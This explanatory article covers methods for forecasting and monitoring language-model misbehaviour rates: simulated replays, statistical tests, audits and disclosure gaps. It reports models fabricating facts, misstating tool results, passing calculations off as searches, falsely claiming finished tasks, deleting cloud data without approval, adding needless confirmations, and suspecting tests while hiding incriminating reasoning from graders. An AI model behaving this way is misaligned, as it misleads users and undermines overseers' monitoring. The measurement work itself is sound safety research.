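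Three of those five disagreements concern extremism, where the models tied because none gave an unsafe reply to the Challenging Prompts. A tie is counted as a wrong answer in the study. The simulation's forecasts for extremism rested on differences of about 0.5 per 100,000, or roughly one reply in a sample of 200,000. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times. The simulation still looks better, but 9 against 7 is much weaker evidence than 12 against 7.

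Both methods got the direction of one large change wrong. They predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. When the study added the kinds of misbehaviour that Challenging Prompts do not cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes.

### Predicting the rate itself

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the 60 pairs of misbehaviour type and release, measured on a logarithmic scale so that a doubling counts the same for rare and common misbehaviour. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

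The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation between forecast and outcome is about 0.88, based on the published rates. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87, and the median error is close to 1.5 either way. The table shows some of these rates per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking is the failure described earlier, in which the model passes off a calculation as a search.

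| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in misstated tool results almost exactly. But for fabricated facts, "same rate as last time" was much closer.

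To compare the two methods formally, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of bad replies (the *negative log-likelihood*). For rare events, a forecast p scores worse than a rival forecast b by approximately

θ ln(b/p) + p − b,

where θ is the observed rate. For calculator hacking, θ is 0.000352, p is 0.000017 and b is 0.00011, so the simulation scores worse by about 0.00056. The team averaged these differences over the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It then reversed their signs in every possible combination, about a million in all, to see how often chance would favour the simulation at least as much as the real data did. The answer was 66% of the time (p ≈ 0.66), so the study gives no evidence that simulation beats the previous rate overall.

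Common misbehaviour dominates this average because θ multiplies the first term. Fabricated facts alone moved the total by 0.0010 against the simulation, and misstated tool results moved it by almost as much in the simulation's favour. Without fabricated facts, the total would have favoured the simulation. Because so few categories determined the result, the test was unlikely to detect a modest advantage.

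Williams and colleagues also found that the simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This split is partly built in, because the previous rate is by definition off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and fairly accurate in the second. A developer also can't tell before release which group a category will fall into. Still, repeating the last rate can never predict an increase, and warning of increases is a large part of what developers need from a forecast when deciding whether to release a model.

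The simulation did better against rates derived from Challenging Prompts and was more accurate in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). This baseline was weak because the team converted benchmark scores into production rates using a line fitted, for each category, to only three earlier models. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

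### Forecasts registered in advance

Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses, scoring rule and forecasts publicly, so readers can see what changed later. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026. On 20 April they filed new forecasts from a more realistic replay, and they first looked at the production results the next day. After that, they found and corrected two errors.

| Version | Simulation against previous rates | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
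|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Improved replay, 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

Both errors had made the simulation look better. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look like a poor predictor. A programming error had also weakened the Challenging Prompts baseline. Because the corrections came after the team had seen the outcomes, Williams and colleagues say the final result against Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory.

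In its announcement, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered. The paper uses the more precise term "outcome-blinded", because the team made the scored forecasts after the launch but before seeing its results, so they could not have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4. The forecasts from before the improvement did not beat either baseline at the 0.05 level. For harassment, however, the system card's estimate of about 47 was closer to the actual 63.4 than the later forecast of 36.5.

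The dates are also slightly inconsistent. The team says it registered the first version before the release, but the measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after deployment, which puts the launch on 5 March. Time zones may explain the gap. The discrepancy has little effect on the result, since nobody on the team looked at the outcomes for another six weeks.

### Where the errors came from

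A forecast can fail because users' conversations changed or because the model behaved differently in the replay. Let r(A→B) be the rate of misbehaviour when model A writes replies in conversations taken from model B, and let r(A) be the real rate when A is in use. For GPT-5.4,

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the forecast's total error. The first factor on the right compares two replays that differ only in the source of their conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in inputs. The second compares a replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations with what GPT-5.4 actually did in them, so it measures the error from the replay itself. The two can cancel, for example when one doubles the rate and the other halves it.

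The replay caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, which shows how large the replay's faults could be. If the change in inputs accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, the replay must account for a factor of at least 8. Chance can't explain the miss, because a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the real rate and about three at the forecast rate. The forecast also implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled.

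A two-sample test on the conversations could at best have detected the smaller source of error, the change in inputs.

The first factor also reflects that a different model wrote the earlier turns. If a new model gradually made conversations worse, replays of the two sets would give different rates. The differences were modest for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but these are closely related models in the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the same would hold after a large jump in capability.

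### Checking the replay before release

A developer can measure the replay's faults before launch by replaying the current model's own conversations and comparing the result with what the model did originally. OpenAI has done this for later releases, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the method as "still experimental" because the check on GPT-5.4 showed biases that were sometimes significant.

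OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the same check on GPT-5.5, with a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Some of the misaligned-behaviour errors were too large to be noise. These figures leave out any change in traffic between releases, so they are not directly comparable with the original study's median error of 1.5.

OpenAI also now makes forecasts by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that a fault affecting both equally cancels out. For example, the simulated harassment rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, well below the real rates of 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the simulated rates (36.5/37.6) gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its real rate than 36.5 was.

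The correction can also make a forecast worse. For non-violent wrongdoing, the uncorrected forecast of 12.0 was close to the actual 11.4, but applying the correction gives 8.0. Taking a ratio removes errors the two simulations share, but it adds the second simulation's sampling noise and can't correct errors that affect only the new model.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that disallowed mental health responses would fall by about 40%. It flagged these changes using a significance level of 0.1, without correcting for multiple tests. If nothing had changed in 20 independent categories, about two would still be flagged.

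OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation software too much since making them. While a method is still changing quickly, a developer could avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and sampling rules until it has scored the forecasts made with them, even if it uses better graders and rules for the next model.

### Variation within one deployment

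Rates of misbehaviour also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within each deployment with how much rates changed from one model to the next. At the median across categories, the variation within a deployment was larger. The change between models was larger only among the categories with the most variation.

According to the study, some of the weekly variation reflects updates to the system prompt and other adjustments after launch. Some is probably sampling noise. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates came from this sample, a misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice in a typical week, so its measured rate could easily double or fall to zero by chance.

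The variation helps to explain why the previous rate is such a strong baseline. It also limits how accurate any single forecast can be. GPT-5.4's "actual" rates come from two weeks in March, and a different two weeks would have given somewhat different rates. A developer could publish each forecast with a range based on past weekly variation, so that readers can tell an ordinary fluctuation from a failed prediction.

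### Forecasts from old public conversations

Outsiders can't sample OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay WildChat conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of them, then compared the results with production. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

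That is surprisingly good for conversations that are two to three years old. It suggests that much of a model's misbehaviour in ordinary chat doesn't depend on the latest topics or habits.

Sheahan and Carroll give slightly different figures for the same approach, with an average error of roughly a factor of three. For misaligned behaviour alone, their average is 3.6 when the grader can read the model's private reasoning and 4.0 when it can't, while the paper gives 2.5 and 3.1. They explain that they added o3 and GPT-5 to the paper's three models. They also use 19 categories of misbehaviour instead of 20. Both sources support the conclusion that an outside auditor without access to the reasoning loses some accuracy but not most of it.

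In Sheahan and Carroll's wider analysis, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate, but the correlation was only 0.65. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agentic work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

The average of 37 for these six categories and the average of 3.6 for all eight categories of misaligned behaviour must be different kinds of average. An error expressed as a factor can't be below 1, so an ordinary average would be at least 37 for the six and therefore at least 28 for all eight. A few enormous ratios probably account for most of the 37. WildChat clearly predicts some agentic failures very badly, but a typical error may be much smaller. Calculator hacking, one of the six, appeared in GPT-5.1's WildChat replies at a rate similar to production.

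Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the simulated-audit tool described earlier, the replay and Petri rankings were almost identical. The experiment shows that the method can be run on other companies' models, but it does not test the forecasts, because it included no production rates from those companies.

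All the production checks in these publications come from OpenAI and concern its own models. Williams and colleagues note that WildChat might suit those models unusually well, because it consists of conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT. They encourage other developers to measure how well public data predict their own models' behaviour.

### Finding misbehaviour that nobody has listed

Forecasts cover only the misbehaviours on the list, so the third step of the method looks for new ones. OpenAI applied its automated search to a simulation of GPT-5.1 after the fact, and the search found calculator hacking, which had first appeared with that model. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the whole study, so the result is only weak evidence that the search would find rare ones.

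For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. This threshold is based on the sample of about 700,000 production conversations. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times in that sample on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds at that rate, the chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

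The search of production conversations found nothing new. But the 5% figure depends on the search catching every behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and one retrospective success doesn't establish that it does.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Coding agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and services, so OpenAI uses another model to imitate the tools. In a simulation of its own employees' coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions than GPT-5.5 that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. This agreement is useful evidence, but the simulation partly used sessions from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was not a pure forecast from the older model's traffic.

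For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. A model can therefore suspect a test even when the replayed tasks come from real work.

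The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so part of the gap may reflect how readily Astra mentions tests. When OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although Astra could still have done better because it suspected a test without saying so.

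### What a good forecast can still miss

A forecast is accurate if it matches the rate that the same grader finds after release. If the grader misses half the harassment in both the simulation and production, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. False alarms can matter even more for rare misbehaviour. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds about 10 false alarms per 100,000 replies, which is more than the measured rate for self-harm or extremism.

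OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes the grader to flag facts as fabricated when they aren't, and that the effect may differ between models. For many kinds of deception, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning for evidence of intent. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to include incriminating information, so a forecast of less deception could partly mean that the grader detects less of it.

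Even with a perfect grader, simulations can't detect the rarest failures, and changes in the rates of less rare ones are hard to detect. If a new model doubles the rate of some misbehaviour from 5 to 10 per 100,000, two simulations of 200,000 replies each would produce about 10 and 20 cases. A significance test at the 0.05 level would miss that difference more than half the time.

When a launch adds a new tool, replaying more past conversations doesn't help. The developer has to write tests for the tool or run a beta test, and then replace the forecast with measurements as real use begins.

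## Repeated testing after release and what outsiders can check

Once the new model is in use, the developer can compare the evaluation set with the traffic the model receives and repeat the comparison every week. But the error rates of an ordinary two-sample test hold only if the developer runs the test once.

### How repeated looks inflate false alarms

Suppose that P = Q and the developer draws new samples for a test every week at the 0.05 level. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. If the developer instead adds each week's data to a growing pool and retests the pool, the rate climbs more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for a trial that compares two equally good treatments:

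| Tests at the 0.05 level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is certain to come eventually.

Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level at each look: 0.0158 for five looks, 0.0106 for ten and 0.0075 for twenty. He illustrates it with data from a lymphoma trial, analysed as if five looks had been planned. At the last look, 34% of patients had responded to one treatment and 53% to the other, with a p-value of about 0.04. That would be significant in a single test but is above 0.0158, so Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive. The remedy requires the developer to fix the number of looks in advance, which is awkward when nobody knows how long the service will run.

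### Betting against the null hypothesis

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, review tests that stay valid however often someone looks and whenever they stop. These tests treat evidence as winnings in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, build such a game around a classifier. In its simplest form it works like this:

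1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Toss a fair coin to decide whether the next input comes from deployment or from the evaluation set.
3. Have the classifier guess the source, and stake a fraction λ of the current wealth on the guess.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ if the guess is right and by 1 − λ if it is wrong.
5. Reject P = Q if the wealth ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a significance level of 0.05.

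If P = Q, every guess is right with probability ½, so the average multiplier is ½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1 and no strategy has an expected gain. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. This limit holds for the whole test, so the developer can check the wealth after every prompt.

The wealth at any moment is an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis. If the developer chooses each new bet using only past data, the multipliers from successive batches can be combined by multiplying them, whereas p-values can't be combined this way.

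Suppose the developer stakes 10% of its wealth on each guess and works in batches of 100 inputs.

| Batch | Correct guesses | Batch multiplies wealth by | Wealth so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 2 | 48 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 61 | 5.50 | 4.49 |
| 4 | 58 | 3.01 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 57 | 2.46 | 33.4 |

The first batch, for example, gives 1.1⁵⁶ × 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 2.02. The wealth passes 20 in the fifth batch, and the test rejects. An ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly 300 inputs would have rejected after the third batch, with 165 correct guesses and a p-value of 0.042. The test based on wealth needs more inputs here because it lets testers stop at any time.

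The developer can retrain the classifier after each batch, so every input serves first as a test case and then as training data. It can also adjust λ, but only before seeing the next result. Podkopaev and Ramdas set λ by a formula based on past bets and let the payoff depend on how confident the classifier is. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) does the same for MMD, with payoffs based on a witness function estimated from earlier data.

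Small differences are still hard to find by betting. With a classifier that is right 52% of the time and the best possible stake of 4%, the wealth takes about 3,700 inputs on average to reach 20. The ordinary accuracy test needs about 3,900 for 80% power. In the running example of one missing prompt in 1,000, the wealth would take about six million inputs to reach 20.

As with other classifier tests, multiple prompts from the same user can cause false alarms. The developer can avoid this by betting on only one prompt per user or template. Low wealth, like a high p-value, is not evidence that P = Q. To show a close match, the developer has to bet against the hypothesis that the difference between P and Q is at least the equivalence margin.

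### When inputs move and when harm rises

Real traffic drifts constantly, so a test of P = Q that runs long enough will trigger an alarm, often over a harmless change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose an alarm based on the model's error rate instead. They compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate before deployment and a lower confidence bound on the rate since, and trigger the alarm only if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so continuous monitoring does not increase the false-alarm rate.

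They tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10%. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them didn't consistently push the error rate past the tolerance. Shifting and distorting their position consistently did, although a person would arguably find this the mildest of the three changes. A test on the images alone could have detected all three changes, but it couldn't have shown which one raised the error rate past the tolerance.

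The method needs labels, which for a language model means grading a sample of real replies. Suppose a model gives 10 harmful replies per 100,000 and the developer wants to know if that rate doubles. The best bet against "no more than 10 per 100,000" multiplies the wealth by 2 for each harmful reply and by about 0.9999 for each harmless one. If the rate doubles, the wealth will reach 20 after about 78,000 graded replies on average.

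Suppose the rise came from a new kind of prompt, one in 10,000, on which the model always fails. The best possible accuracy test on the prompts would need about 618 million of them for 80% power. After release, grading replies is therefore a far better way to detect a rare failure than comparing prompts, provided the grader's false alarms are rarer than the harm. Comparing prompts is still useful for explaining an alarm, and it can sometimes give an earlier one, for instance when a new language appears in the traffic before anyone using it has been harmed.

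When conditions may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) track the average risk since deployment, which responds slowly to a sudden change. If the harm rate doubles after 50 stable weeks, the average will have risen by only 2% a week later. A developer can instead start a new test every week and respond to the first one that rejects. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, but at the 0.05 level the average wait for one is at least 20 weeks. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay before a true alarm shrinks as the increase in risk grows.

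### A monitor for safety classifiers

Many services run a safety classifier, a model that scores each prompt for harmfulness. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether the scores alone reveal a change in traffic. Its monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with those in an early reference window. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. The 800 runs covered every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds.

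The monitor detected the change in 86.8% of runs, counting only those with no alarm before the change and none on a matching stream that didn't change. With the shorter window, detection took 39.7 prompts on average. The task was easy because the stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Leong says the experiment measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. In a simulation where only part of the stream changed, the monitor needed about 20% of prompts to be new to detect the change 80% of the time. A method that adds up small deviations over time needed 4%, and took about 930 prompts.

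One classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless traffic came from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. The developer had calibrated the alarm on traffic that was too uniform, so ordinary variety looked like a shift. A monitor therefore needs a representative reference sample as much as an evaluation does.

### An audit with a tolerance

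An outsider with no access to traffic can still check whether the model has changed. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send the same prompts to a baseline model and to the current one, score both replies for a behaviour such as toxicity, and bet that the scores differ. For each prompt, the wealth is multiplied by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε,

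where b and b′ are the two scores and φ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to bring out the difference. Dividing by e^ε works like a fee on every bet. If the average gap in φ is no more than the tolerance ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the auditor can't expect to profit from differences that small.

Richter and colleagues set ε = 0 and tested three open models against 30 versions whose safety training they had removed to varying degrees. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. False alarms stayed below 5% when they compared each original model with itself.

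They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, which made it more toxic. When they set the tolerance ε to 0.0038, the estimated distance between two sampling settings of the same model, the test flagged all five versions. At larger tolerances it stopped flagging them, as intended. For one version, though, two tolerances that should have produced no alarms produced three in 24 runs, possibly because the true distance was only an estimate.

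Tying the tolerance to a familiar change is sensible, but 0.0038 can't be converted directly into a number of harmful replies. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger. The auditor chooses the prompts, so a clean result describes the model's behaviour only on those prompts and doesn't show whether they resemble deployment traffic.

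### Making a claim of similarity checkable

Only the developer can compare an evaluation set with real traffic, and it also chooses the slice of traffic, the features and the test. Each choice can hide a difference. Publishing the choices beforehand, as OpenAI did with its GPT-5.4 forecasts, removes much of this freedom. An outside auditor could remove more:

1. The developer publishes the sampling frame, representation, statistic, equivalence margin and sample size, along with the test's power against several planted differences.
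2. It then publishes a cryptographic hash of the traffic log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log.
3. The auditor draws a random number that determines which users enter the sample.
4. The auditor's code runs on the developer's computers, and only the statistic, its confidence interval and the measured power leave the building.

The hash can't show that the log was complete when it was hashed. To check this, the auditor can hold conversations with the service through ordinary accounts and later look for them in the log. If the developer had dropped a random 10% of conversations and the auditor had planted 30, the chance of finding them all would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But if the developer had dropped only conversations about self-harm, 30 planted questions about cooking would all still be there, so the auditor has to plant the kinds of conversations a developer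 might prefer to leave out.

### What privacy costs in power

Running the auditor's code in place does not reduce the test's power, because the statistic is the same as it would be on an open dataset. But published statistics can reveal information about individuals, especially when they are released weekly. *Differential privacy* limits this by adding random noise, so that including or removing any one person changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. (This ε measures privacy and is unrelated to Richter and colleagues' tolerance.) If each person can contribute up to m prompts to a count, the usual noise has a standard deviation of √2 × m/ε.

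In the earlier sample of 5,000 prompts, 25 from each of 200 users, setting ε = 1 gives the noise a standard deviation of about 35 prompts. If 30% of prompts concern programming, clustering already reduces the effective sample size for that share to 1,470, and the noise reduces it further to about 1,090. This loss is tolerable, and it shrinks in larger samples because the noise in a share is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, while sampling error is inversely proportional only to the square root of that number.

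The noise increases the required sample size much more for rare prompts. The missing kind supplies only five of the 5,000 production prompts, too few to detect with noise of 35. If the evaluation sample contains none, a reported count would have to exceed about 58 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Reaching that with 80% power takes about 82,000 prompts from each source, compared with 6,700 without the noise. Weekly reports require even more noise. If the same people appear every week and the total ε for a year is 1, simple budgeting gives each report an ε of 1/52, which makes the noise 52 times as large.

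### What developers disclose now

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields for each category of harm. The fields include exact counts of trials and harmful replies, the effective sample size, a confidence bound, a minimum detectable effect fixed in advance, and the strongest claim the design supports. In nine public disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact numerator and denominator of a harm rate, and none that described how the trials depended on each other. The template also has a field for the distance between the evaluation and each part of deployment traffic. This field should include the features and bandwidth used to compute it, and the distance between two ordinary weeks of traffic for comparison.

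OpenAI warns that the error rates in its GPT-6 Astra system card don't represent average traffic. Readers therefore know not to treat the rates as forecasts, but they can't tell from the warning how wrong such forecasts would be.

Outsiders also need to know that the model in use is the one the developer tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed public documentation from seven developers and six hosting companies and found that none of the 13 met the full chain-of-custody standard. That standard required an exact version of the evaluated model, a version label that users can see when they call the service, and a clear account of which changes trigger a new evaluation or narrow the old claims.

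Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine developers on similar questions.

| What outsiders can find or do | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| See version labels in the programming interface | 9 |
| Read numerical safety results | 7 |
| Benchmark the model under the terms of service | 3 |
| Find the exact version that the developer evaluated | 1 |
| Confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

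Anthropic is the one exception in the fourth row, and only in part. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says that evaluations used the final released version, but some dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal versions. OpenAI's GPT-5 card names only the model family, while the API offers dated versions. DeepSeek kept the label "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months.

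Abraham and Bucknall read the terms strictly when they count six developers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly, and the other five have broader clauses about competing products that might or might not cover a safety audit. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence. Linking a test to the product is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each model with a hash of its contents, and anyone who records the hash can later request the identical version.

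### Rules about changes after release

The EU's AI Act requires documentation and monitoring after release, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds measures on documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. Abraham and Bucknall object that frameworks like these often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining when a developer must disclose the change or repeat its evaluations. The European Commission's guidelines do give an indicative threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning, and a new system prompt or filter can change behaviour with almost no computing.

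They propose three triggers instead. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in replies to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation, and any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters or tools would require a public log entry. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and acknowledge that a developer could keep its model steady on the fixed prompts while its replies to other prompts drift. All three triggers depend on changes to the developer's system, so none would require a new test if the system stayed the same while its traffic moved away from the evaluation set.
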